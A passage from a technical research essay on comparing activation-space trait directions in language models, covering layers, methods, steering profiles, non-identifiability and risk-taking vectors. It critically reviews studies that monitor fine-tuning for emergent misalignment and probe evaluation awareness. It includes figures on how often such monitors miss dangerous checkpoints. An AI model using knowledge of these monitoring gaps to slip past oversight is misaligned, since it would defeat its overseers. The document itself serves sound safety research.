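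Another remedy is to map one layer to the other. If h1 and h2 are a token's activations at the two layers, the researcher finds a matrix M and a constant vector c such that h2 ≈ Mh1 + c on ordinary text. When v1 and v2 are differences in means, the researcher then compares Mv1 with v2. A probe's weights must instead be multiplied by the inverse transpose of M to keep the same scores. If M is a rotation, the two rules are the same.

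In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred activations between different language models using a simple map, made up of a rotation and a single scaling factor. The receiving model completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but completed it with "Paris" when they replaced its activation at "Germany" with a converted activation for "France" from another model. The median success rate for such transfers was 41%, compared with 55% when they used the receiving model's own activation for "France". More flexible maps rarely did better. These results make a simple map between two layers of one model plausible, but they don't establish that one exists.

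A map between layers can also be based on causal effects. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes a matrix J for each layer, which gives the final layer's average response to a small change at that layer. Multiplying two directions from different layers by their respective J matrices expresses both in the final layer's coordinates, where they can be compared. This comparison gives most weight to the parts of a direction that affect the final layer.

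Two directions can agree closely after mapping even if neither captures the trait. If h2 = Mh1 + c holds for every text, it also holds for the average over the sycophantic texts and the average over the others. Subtracting one average from the other gives v2 = Mv1 exactly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. Comparing directions from the same examples at two layers therefore tests the map, not the trait. A test of the trait needs different examples at each layer, such as instructions at layer 10 and stories at layer 20.

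The simplest way to avoid assuming that layers share coordinates is to compare directions only within a layer and repeat the whole matrix at other layers. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions for the two kinds of agreement one layer at a time and found that their cosine fell from 0.99 to 0.07 with depth.

### Evidence for shared coordinates

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved individual neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons at different depths. Each neuron in a feed-forward step adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,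 Part 2*, describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

This makes cosines between layers more defensible. If a vector means about the same thing at whichever layer the model adds it, the coordinates at two layers are approximately comparable. A low cosine between the sycophancy directions at those layers is then less likely to come from a change of coordinates, and more likely to mean that the sycophantic and candid answers differ in other ways at the later layer than at the earlier one.

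However, the result doesn't show that concept directions stay constant across layers. A difference in means combines what many neurons and attention heads have added, and later layers can add information that earlier ones lacked. Probe weights may change even when the meaning of each vector is fixed, because they also depend on the activation covariance, which can differ between layers. The finding covers most layers, not all, so researchers should check the ones they use. For example, they could steer at layer 20 with the direction from layer 10 and see whether the effect is the same as at layer 10.

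*Steering at the Source* compares persona vectors between layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and finds that their cosines shift sharply at certain depths. It repeats the comparison with ordinary activations from 1,000 general questions. The cosines for these activations shift sharply at different layers, and in Llama they do not shift sharply where the main persona shifts occur. The paper concludes that the persona shifts are specific to persona information. This result is consistent with the layers sharing coordinates, but it is a weak test because most of an ordinary activation is common to all texts. The cosine could stay high even if the small remainder, which contains the trait, rotated.

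### Choosing a layer for each trait

The best layer for a concept direction depends on how the direction will be used. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, compared the layer where a concept separates most clearly from its opposite with a slightly later one, where the concept's direction stops rotating. Removing the direction at the later layer reduced the separation more in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. For negation in GPT-2-XL, removal at the clearest layer left 59% of the original separation, while removal at the later layer left 31%. In Google's Gemma models, however, the later layer was more effective in only 44% of cases.

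*Persona Matters* and *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) both used the same layer for every trait within a model. The second paper chose the best layer and steering strength for each model by experiment. Choosing the best layer separately for each trait may improve the individual monitors, but it confounds trait with layer in the matrix.

Suppose the sycophancy directions come from layer 16 and the evil directions from layer 20. The matrix still lists the cosine between the sycophancy and evil directions obtained from instructions as overlap within one method, although the layers differ. In Case 1 of the worked example, this overlap was 0.65, of which the instructions contributed 0.25. If the instructions' contribution points in unrelated directions at the two layers, it no longer adds to the cosine, and the overlap falls to 0.40 or less. The two sycophancy directions both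 come from layer 16, so their agreement is still 0.55. This agreement now exceeds the overlap, so the matrix passes the central comparison it failed before, although neither trait has become more distinct.

Picking the layer with the highest agreement also overstates it. If 28 layers have the same true agreement and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.10 too high on average. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real bias is smaller but not zero. Said and colleagues avoided it by choosing the layer on one set of topics and measuring agreement on another.

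The same precaution works for a full matrix if the researcher chooses one layer for all the traits. If the monitors must use layer 16 for sycophancy and layer 20 for evil, the researcher can extract directions for both traits at both layers and compare them within each layer.

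## Overlap between different traits and its causes

A sycophancy direction and an evil direction can be similar for three reasons. Both may contain a general difference between good and bad behaviour, called a shared evaluative axis. The extraction may have added something unrelated to either trait to both directions, such as a reaction to unusual instructions. Or the traits themselves may be correlated, so that a model that becomes more sycophantic also tends to become more evil. Better examples can remove an artefact of the extraction, but if the traits are correlated, directions with no overlap would misrepresent them.

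### The entries each cause raises

The decomposition from the worked example shows where each cause appears in the matrix. Suppose the trait part accounts for 0.40 of each vector's squared length and noise for the other 0.60. The table shows how the matrix changes if an evaluative axis or an artefact replaces 0.20 of the noise, or if the trait parts of different traits have a cosine of 0.5 with each other.

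| | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method | Different traits, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the causes | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared evaluative axis | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Artefact specific to each method | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Artefact common to all methods | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Traits that really go together | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every cause raises the overlap between different traits within a method to 0.20, so researchers can't distinguish the causes with only one method. Adding a second method reveals artefacts specific to each method, but not those that both share. The averages also can't show whether the overlap comes from an evaluative axis or from related traits. Both explanations fit an average cosine of 0.60 for the same trait across methods and 0.20 for different traits, whether within or across methods. Related traits produce these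 averages if the trait component makes up 0.60 of each vector's squared length and the components for different traits have a cosine of one third.

The individual entries in the matrix are more informative because each cause of overlap affects them differently. A common artefact makes every pair of traits more similar. A shared evaluative axis makes good traits similar to one another and opposite to bad ones. A real relationship affects only particular pairs, and by Campbell and Fiske's criterion, the same pairs should stand out whichever methods are used to find the directions.

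### Shifts common to every prompt or training run

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found an artefact of this kind while studying how models pass on hidden preferences. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B system prompts such as "You love ravens" and asked them to continue lists of numbers or symbols. For each of 16 traits (eight animals and eight emotions), they subtracted the activations under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" from those under the trait prompt. The cosines between the resulting shifts for different traits ranged from 0.56 to 0.96, and 77% to 95% of the reproducible shift was common to all the traits.

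Loving, hating and merely thinking about a target produced similar shifts, with cosines of 0.81 to 0.89, so a good-versus-bad axis can't explain this overlap. Kim and Choi describe the common part as a general effect of attending to a target. Only the trait prompt names a target, so the subtraction leaves this effect in every vector. Contrasting "You love ravens" with "You hate ravens" would cancel most of this effect.

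The part specific to each trait was small but reliable. Kim and Choi isolated it by subtracting another trait's shift, then banned the symbols the lists would normally use. In all 192 combinations of trait, format and model, the new vector was closer to the same trait's earlier vector than to those of the other seven traits in the group. Two traits can therefore be easy to tell apart even when their raw directions have a cosine of 0.9. But for a trait such as loving ravens, the specific part may represent ravens more than the love of them. Models told to love an animal often favoured similar numbers to those told to think about it, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.78.

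Fine-tuning can also add the same component to every direction. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait. They defined each trait's direction as the average change in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that their analysis of behaviour had identified as opposites. A common axis accounted for 52% of each direction's length, or about 27% of its squared length.

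This axis can't be mainly evaluative either, because a good-versus-bad axis would produce negative cosines between good traits and bad ones. Each direction is found by subtracting the untrained model from a trained copy, so it includes the effects that any training on such examples would have. The 24 copies started from a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so learning to answer in the style of the examples could account for much of the shift they share. Subtracting a copy trained on neutral answers instead of the untrained model would test this.

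Hunter and colleagues trained newer models on neutral data and measured changes in behaviour rather than activations. Across 24 traits and three models, the changes after neutral training had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the average changes after training on other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change also closely matched the difference between the model and its base version (rank correlation 0.88), so fine-tuning may have undone some of the assistant training. That explanation can't apply to the 24 directions, because the training that produced them started from a base model.

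Even with the common axis removed, traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs (p = 0.68), contrary to expectation. Of six groupings found in behaviour, only empathy reappeared above chance. Removing the mean of 24 vectors forces their average cosine to about −1/23, or −0.04, which is a small effect and applies to both kinds of pair alike. Noise is a more serious concern because Hunter and colleagues trained only one copy per trait, so they could not test whether the remaining parts of the directions would recur in a second run.

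### Six directions for metacognition

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) reports both strong overlap and near-independence for the same traits. The paper covers six states: awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, effort, the audience's expertise, and how strictly to keep to the question. The researchers built 200 pairs of prompts for each state and used five models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters.

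Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the six differences in means in each model. The first component explained 68% to 97% of the variance, which they interpret as a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified". This interpretation is doubtful because both prompts in a pair are modified. For evaluation awareness, one prompt includes a warning that the answer will be scored, and the other presents the question as a casual one from a friend. Subtracting one mean from the other should cancel any response to the presence of an extra sentence. The centring in principal component analysis would also normally remove a signal present to the same degree in all six vectors.

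One component can dominate even when the vectors don't overlap. Suppose six vectors are at right angles, one with length 10 and the others with length 1. The first component explains about 95% of the variance because it follows the long vector. Such a difference in length could arise if asking for an immediate answer instead of full reasoning changes the activations far more than changing the audience does. Scaling the six vectors to the same length before the analysis would remove this ambiguity.

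Li and colleagues also trained logistic probes for each state. No two probes in the same model had a cosine above 0.25, and the average absolute cosine was below 0.06 in every model. They conclude that the six states are structurally independent, but they don't report how reliable the probe directions are. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes had an estimated agreement of only about 0.3 across separate questions. If the metacognition probes were equally unreliable, even two probes for the same state would have a cosine of only about 0.3.

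Some of their results support this concern. In the smallest model, the probe for strictness was right 50% of the time, which is chance, and its cosines with the other probes were at most 0.05 in absolute value. In Llama-4-Scout, the probe for audience expertise was right only 43% of the time and had cosines of 0.00 with all the others. Probes that failed to detect the state they were meant to detect therefore passed the test of independence as easily as accurate ones.

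The probe accuracies for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout are uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/7, as they would be with seven test items, although the stated design should leave 80. Guessing gets at least five of seven items right, an accuracy of 0.71 or higher, 23% of the time. Li and colleagues chose the best of Llama-4-Scout's 48 layers for each state, so the accuracy of 0.71 for three of the states is about what guessing could produce.

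The cosines also compare probes from different layers, because each probe came from the layer where it was most accurate. In Qwen3-14B, the probes for evaluation awareness and perceived risk both came from layer 6 and had a cosine of 0.16, the second highest of the 15. The probe for audience expertise came from layer 18, and its cosines were all between −0.02 and 0.02. Nguyen and colleagues studied hints in multiple-choice questions. In Gemma-3 12B, three of their steering vectors for the same hint had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, while a fourth, from layer 3, aligned with none of them. The fourth vector also came from a different dataset, so the layer may not be the only cause. Their study nonetheless treats directions from different depths as comparable.

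Two probes can be nearly at right angles even if their traits change the activations in almost the same way. The metacognition data don't show whether the six states overlap. A fair test would use one layer, convert the probes to patterns, and compare the cosines with split-half agreement. Adding all six probe directions at once doesn't answer the question either, because only 16 of 30 behavioural scores across the five models moved in the predicted direction, and about 15 would do so by chance.

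### Measuring a good-versus-bad axis

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for an evaluative axis in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for four desirable traits (honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction) and three they classed as undesirable (sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence). Each direction is the difference in means between system prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that contradict it. The table shows average cosines, with the last row calculated from the first two.

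| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between desirable traits | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Between undesirable traits | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Desirable with undesirable | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Desirable with undesirable, predicted from one axis | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.37 |

The prediction assumes that every desirable trait contains the axis with weight p and every undesirable trait contains it with weight −q. The first two rows then equal p² and q², and the third should equal −pq. The prediction fits three models fairly well but not Qwen, where the undesirable traits have almost no overlap on average.

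The negative cosines show that the overlap doesn't come mainly from an artefact that affects all seven directions in the same way. Some of it does come from the prompts. The prompts that contradict power-seeking ask the model to be "fully corrigible", so the power-seeking direction partly contains the reverse of corrigibility. This can't explain all the overlap, because even if power-seeking and corrigibility had the lowest cosine in Llama, −0.58, the other eleven pairs of desirable and undesirable traits would still average −0.36. But all the directions come from system prompts, so the axis could still reflect something common to instructions to behave well. Extracting the directions with a second method, such as stories, would show whether the same pattern appears without system prompts.

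Nghiem and colleagues used the directions to track models during fine-tuning, including on data known to cause general misalignment. One axis explained 78.6% of the variance in how the seven scores changed. Because the traits overlap, even random changes to the activations would often look one-dimensional. In 5% of simulations with random changes, one axis explained at least 54.5% of the variance. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths problems moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far, so movement along the axis is not specific to harmful training.

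The axis was also a poor substitute for the individual scores. A monitor based only on the distance moved along it missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), while one that used all seven scores missed 1.8% and one that used only the honesty score missed 2.8%. The honesty direction therefore contains useful information that the shared axis lacks, and the other six directions add little to it for detecting dangerous checkpoints.

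A common component might also represent similarity to the default assistant rather than good versus bad. Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits and interpret the main axis of variation this way. It ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Comparing each trait with the assistant's ordinary activations supports their interpretation, because the least similar traits in Gemma 2 27B included "poetic" and "romantic" as well as "petty". Good behaviour and assistant-like behaviour overlap heavily in the traits that safety researchers usually study, so a small matrix of such traits can't separate them.

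To isolate evaluation, a researcher can cross it with description. For example, thrifty and stingy people both spend little, but one word is praise and the other criticism. Generous and extravagant people both spend freely, and again only one word is praise. Let evaluation account for e² of each vector's squared length and spending for f². If the vectors share nothing else, the cosines are

thrifty with generous = e² − f²

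thrifty with extravagant = −(e² + f²)

Cosines of 0.10 and −0.50 would give e² = 0.30 and f² = 0.20, so evaluation would account for 30% of each vector even though the two good traits barely overlap. The same design could separate evaluation from similarity to the assistant by including good traits that are unlike the assistant and bad traits that are like it.

### Independent vectors and independent behaviour

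The choice of traits also affects how much their directions overlap. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compared three sets of traits in three families of models. Vectors for the Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, which come from personality tests, had an effective rank of 97% to 99% of the maximum, compared with 85% for an ad hoc collection of traits. The paper attributes trait independence mainly to how the set of traits is designed, not to the model.

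Effective rank measures how many separate dimensions a set of vectors occupies, but there are several ways to calculate it. Applying the formula for effective dimensions from the section on activation space to k vectors of length 1, all with cosine c between them, gives a share of

1 / (1 + (k − 1)c²)

For five traits, an effective rank of 97% corresponds to a cosine of 0.09 between the vectors, and 85% corresponds to a cosine of 0.21. Under another common definition, which uses the entropy of the vectors' singular values, the corresponding cosines are 0.29 and 0.67. An effective rank near 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that the vectors are nearly at right angles. Unreliable vectors also have a high effective rank, because noise pushes them towards right angles.

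Other studies of the Big Five disagree about the overlap. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes personality traits as approximately orthogonal directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) places them in a shared low-rank subspace. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, Findings of ACL 2026) reports substantial cosine overlap between directions extracted from texts that show high or low levels of each trait. These studies all use personality traits from psychology, so the choice of framework alone can't guarantee independent vectors.

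Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim also tested whether removing the overlap makes the traits independent in behaviour. Their strictest procedure adjusts all five vectors together until every pair is at right angles. They steered the models towards and away from each trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table shows the effect on the steered trait and the largest effect on any other trait, each averaged over the five steered traits.

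| | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, at right angles | Ministral-8B, original | Ministral-8B, at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the target trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest effect on another trait | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The side effects were about as large as the intended effects and hardly shrank. Fluency fell, most for extraversion, where it dropped from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering towards the trait and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering away. The NeurIPS workshop paper similarly found that making its vectors orthogonal one after another had a negligible effect on behaviour.

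Geometry explains part of this result. Suppose two vectors have a cosine of 0.50, so the angle between them is 60°. The symmetric adjustment turns each by 15°, in opposite directions, to make the angle 90°. Each new vector then has a cosine of about 0.97 (cos 15°) with its original and about 0.26 (cos 75°) with the other trait's original. The new vectors don't overlap, but steering with one still pushes the model towards the other trait's original direction about half as strongly as before.

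Even if the directions for two traits are at right angles in activation space, their effects on behaviour might not be separate, because later layers can respond to both directions in the same way.

The side effects also fit an evaluative axis. In all ten combinations of model and trait, before and after the adjustment, the largest side effect of steering towards a desirable trait was also desirable. For example, more openness came with less neuroticism or more agreeableness. Bhandari and colleagues describe such changes as movement along "a broader social axis". But one language model rated all five traits, so a halo effect like the one Thorndike suspected in ratings of teachers could produce the same pattern even if the steered models had no such axis.

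### Why zero overlap is the wrong target

Human traits are themselves correlated. Hunter and colleagues list correlations from psychology of about −0.40 between honesty-humility and narcissism and 0.30 to 0.40 between narcissism and the need for power. Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, so these figures also contain method variance, but few psychologists would expect the true correlations to be zero. Campbell and Fiske required only that measures of different traits correlate less strongly than measures of the same trait.

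A better target is the correlation between the traits themselves. Suppose human raters score a set of texts for honesty-humility and narcissism, and the two traits correlate at −0.40 across the texts. If each direction's projection scores correlate at 0.8 with the trait it is meant to measure, and the errors are independent, then

same trait, different methods = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

different traits, different methods = 0.8 × 0.8 × (−0.40) ≈ −0.26

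Dividing the second value by the first recovers −0.40. If the two directions' scores were uncorrelated on these texts, at least one direction would be measuring its trait badly.

Cosines need a different target from correlations, because a difference in means can exaggerate the relationship between two traits. Suppose sycophancy and dishonesty change the activations along two perpendicular directions, s and d, each of length 1. In the examples, 75% of the sycophantic answers are also dishonest, compared with 25% of the others, and the same percentages hold with the traits reversed. The difference in means is then s + 0.5d for sycophancy and 0.5s + d for dishonesty. The traits correlate at 0.5 across the examples, but these two directions have a cosine of 1/1.25 = 0.80. Examples in which the traits vary independently would give a cosine of 0, which is correct here because s and d are perpendicular,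 even if the traits usually occur together in ordinary text.

Correlations between human traits may not hold in language models. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 use human correlations to predict how training on one trait would change another. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the measured changes, while the measured changes in the three models correlated with one another at about 0.69. Some predictions had the wrong sign. For instance, training on examples of cooperation made the models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

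Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standardized units, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. The cosine between the two trait directions can't represent this difference because it is the same in either order.

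## Behaviour as a further method

Steering experiments can capture one-way effects between traits. A researcher can steer a model with the sycophancy vector and measure how evil its answers become, then steer with the evil vector and measure how sycophantic they become. The two results may differ. Steering also lets researchers compare directions by their effects. Two vectors that change a model's behaviour in the same way might represent the same trait even if their cosine similarity is low.

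### Steering profiles

To add behaviour to the matrix, the researcher steers the model with each vector at a matched strength and scores the answers for every trait, including those the vector was not meant to change. A vector's effects on all the traits form its steering profile. *SteeringControl* (2025) is a precedent for this scoring, as it evaluates steering methods across many behaviours. In the invented example below, each number is the change from the unsteered model's average score, in standard deviations.

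| Vector | Sycophancy | Evil | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, from instructions (S1) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy, from stories (S2) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Evil, from instructions (E1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The correlation between two rows then replaces the cosine between two vectors. It is 0.98 for S1 and S2, which share a trait, and −0.50 for S1 and E1, which share a method.

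The −0.50 is misleading, because both vectors raise all three scores. A correlation subtracts each profile's average, which has the same effect as centring. Even two perfectly specific vectors, with profiles (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), would correlate at −0.5. The cosine between profiles doesn't subtract the average, so it is better for finding a shared evaluative axis. It is 0 for the two specific vectors and 0.67 for S1 and E1. Three outcomes are also too few for either statistic. Correlations between random profiles have a standard deviation of 1/√(k − 1) for k outcomes, which is 0.71 for three and 0.23 for twenty.

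Vectors of equal length can differ in strength, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. One remedy is to scale each vector by the standard deviation of ordinary activations along it. The comparison also needs random vectors at the same strength, since very strong steering can make answers incoherent in similar ways whatever the vector represents. If one language model scores every trait, a halo effect could also make the profiles look alike.

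For weak steering, a vector's profile is approximately αGv, where α is the strength and each row of G is the gradient of one trait's score. The dot product of two profiles is then

α² v1ᵀGᵀGv2

This is another weighted inner product, like those with Σ and Σ⁻¹. Its weights reflect how sensitive the scores are to each direction, so any part of a vector that doesn't affect the scores has no effect on the comparison.

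### Different vectors with the same effect

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Let o be the model's logits, the numbers it converts into probabilities for the next token. For weak steering,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, holds the change in each logit per unit of each coordinate of h. Now suppose that some non-zero vector v0 has no effect on the logits, so Jv0 = 0. The set of all such vectors is the null space of J. Adding v0 to the steering vector gives

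J(v + v0) = Jv + Jv0 = Jv

so v + v0 changes the logits exactly as v does. Any multiple of v0 works too, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

If behaviour depends only on the sum of two coordinates, as in the earlier example of mentioning a hint, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1). The vector (−1, 2) then has exactly the same steering effect as (1, 0) and (0, 1), although its cosine with (1, 0) is −0.45.

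The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are interchangeable for steering but not for monitoring. A monitor based on (1, 0) measures the first coordinate, and one based on (0, 1) measures the second. If those coordinates are uncorrelated across texts, the two monitors' scores are too.

Real models may not have an exact null space. The Jacobian has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, so in principle every direction could affect some logit. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, and v0 would have to be in the null space for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. They found about 60 effective dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, and a model may respond strongly to a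 change that ordinary prompts never produce. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly check whether their estimate matches the null space of J.

In their experiments, they steered both models on each of five traits with the difference in means and with the first principal component, and classifiers scored the answers for the intended trait. They compared the two vectors' effects using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and counted the vectors as equivalent if d was between −0.2 and 0.2. Eight of the ten pairs met this threshold, and the other two had values of 0.23 and 0.25. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The pair with the cosine of −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, had a d of 0.19.

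In another test, they added a random unit vector at right angles to v and compared the result with v alone on 100 new prompts. Over ten random vectors per trait, the size of d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This is weak evidence of a null space. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only 1/64 along any given direction, so if a trait's score depends mainly on one direction, adding the vector will hardly change the score even if the model has no null space. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the test with 50 random vectors, the average size of d exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten trait-model pairs.

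The added vectors were not in the null space, since they changed the logits. Adding a vector perpendicular to v and equally long changed them 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this change was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the change from replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v removes one vector and adds another, which moves the activations √2 times as far. If the model were equally sensitive to all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, close to the 0.67 to 0.73 measured for Qwen.

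### What a small difference can show

Two vectors usually count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for d lies within the threshold, so failing to find a difference between them is not enough. With 100 independent answers per vector, the standard error of d is about √(2/100) ≈ 0.14, and the interval extends 0.23 on either side of the estimate. At a threshold of 0.2, even an observed difference of zero would then fail to establish equivalence, and each vector would need at least about 135 answers. Using the same prompts for both vectors, as Venkatesh and Kurapath did, can narrow the interval by an amount that depends on how closely the two vectors' scores correlate across prompts.

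The size of the steering effect matters more. If one vector raises politeness by 2.0 standard deviations and another by 1.9, they are good substitutes. Two vectors that raise it by 0.1 and 0 also differ by only 0.1, but neither is much use for steering. The faithfulness study by Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem, since many of its effects were close to zero. A pair of vectors with a cosine of −0.54 is strong evidence for non-identifiability only if both clearly move the score away from its unsteered value in the same direction.

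Venkatesh and Kurapath also report Cohen's d values of around 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in a test across different kinds of prompt, far above their threshold. They attribute these high values to the classifiers' higher variance on complex traits. But Cohen's d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance makes d smaller for the same difference.

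Finally, these comparisons measure only the trait the vectors were meant to change. Two vectors could raise politeness equally while one also lowers truthfulness, and comparing their full steering profiles would detect this. Even matching profiles would show equivalence only for the outcomes the researcher measured.

### Risk-taking in words and in choices

The outcome measure can determine which vectors seem to represent a trait. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for risk-taking using nine methods from four families. Two methods used instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular task, two used the model's own more and less risky choices, three used descriptions of people who take risks, and two used Big Five personality profiles that don't mention risk.

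Kocielnik and colleagues steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured both behaviour and self-report. In the behavioural tasks, the models chose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and each step increased both the reward and the risk of losing it. For self-report, the models answered one questionnaire about risky activities and one about general personality. The researchers applied each vector at the same strength for every outcome, scaled by how much activations vary along it. The effect is the difference in outcome between adding and subtracting the vector, divided by the standard deviation of this difference for random vectors. They counted an effect only if it exceeded the average for random vectors by more than 3.5 of these standard deviations. The table shows medians.

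| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of choices in the games. Whether these vectors appear to capture risk-taking therefore depends on whether a study uses questionnaires or games. No other family of vectors reliably moved both self-report and choices, even when the strength varied from 0.5 to 8 times the standard unit.

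Vectors from task instructions moved both, but their effect on choices came largely from cues about quantity. One instruction was "Flip as many cards as possible", so the vector may have encoded a preference for large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts, including task wording and response format, and removed them from the vectors. The task-instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on choices, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of a random vector. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

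But those vectors kept only 7% of their effect when the model played the other game, so they may represent how to play one game rather than a general willingness to take risks. Risk-taking may not be a single trait in these models. In people, too, it varies between areas of life, and a general factor explains only part of it.

Some of the effects on self-report may also be method variance. The descriptions and the questionnaires both consist of statements about what a person is like, so a vector extracted from the descriptions could affect questionnaire answers through this shared form. Kocielnik and colleagues raise this possibility, and removing the shortcut directions reduced the self-report effects by about a third. For behaviour to serve as an independent method in the matrix, the texts used to extract a vector should have little in common with the test used to score its effects.

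Geometry was more informative here than in the study by Venkatesh and Kurapath. The average absolute cosine was 0.41 higher between vectors that changed the same kind of outcome than between vectors that changed different kinds. The behaviour vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect on choices after the components they shared with the self-report vectors were removed. So a low cosine corresponded to a difference in behaviour here, although the null-space argument shows that this need not be the case.

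Moving two outcomes together doesn't prove that a vector represents one trait either. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector B that moved choices with a vector S that moved self-report:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS

Steering with the sum of the two vectors moved choices and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. Steering with their difference moved them in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A vector that affects both outcomes may therefore be a sum of two largely unrelated vectors. The study covers only risk-taking, so it can't show whether any of these vectors is specific to risk. Testing this would require scoring other traits, such as impatience or a liking for large numbers, under the same steering.

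### One vector with four effects

All these comparisons assume that a stronger vector produces more of the same behaviour, such as more sycophancy. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (November 2026) gives a counterexample: a single vector that, at four different strengths, steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing responses with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steer towards one task each, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

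A matrix built on direction alone can't represent this, because a vector has a cosine of 1 with every positive multiple of itself. The four strengths would count as one direction for one trait, although they produce four behaviours. Steering profiles can reveal the problem if the researcher measures them at several strengths. If the effect is linear, doubling the strength doubles every entry in the profile, and the correlation between the two profiles is 1. If the profile changes shape, the entry in the matrix describes the vector only at the strength tested. Matching strengths between vectors is then harder to justify, because a different choice of strengths could change which vectors seem to agree.

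Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent on objectives designed to produce the effects, so the result shows what is possible in a language model, not what is typical of extracted directions. Hewitt sees no reason to consider averages of activations more natural than optimized vectors, even though a difference in means comes from how activations actually vary between texts, and challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to define it precisely. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may have truly linear effects. The risk-taking vectors are encouraging because the contrast between choices and self-report persisted over a sixteenfold range of strengths. But that check covered only two kinds of outcome, and a vector's effect on other outcomes could still change with strength.

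The counterexample matters less for monitoring, where the projection score is computed from the activations of an unsteered model. The effect of adding the vector at eight times the usual strength does not show whether that score tracks sycophancy across ordinary texts.

### The causal objection

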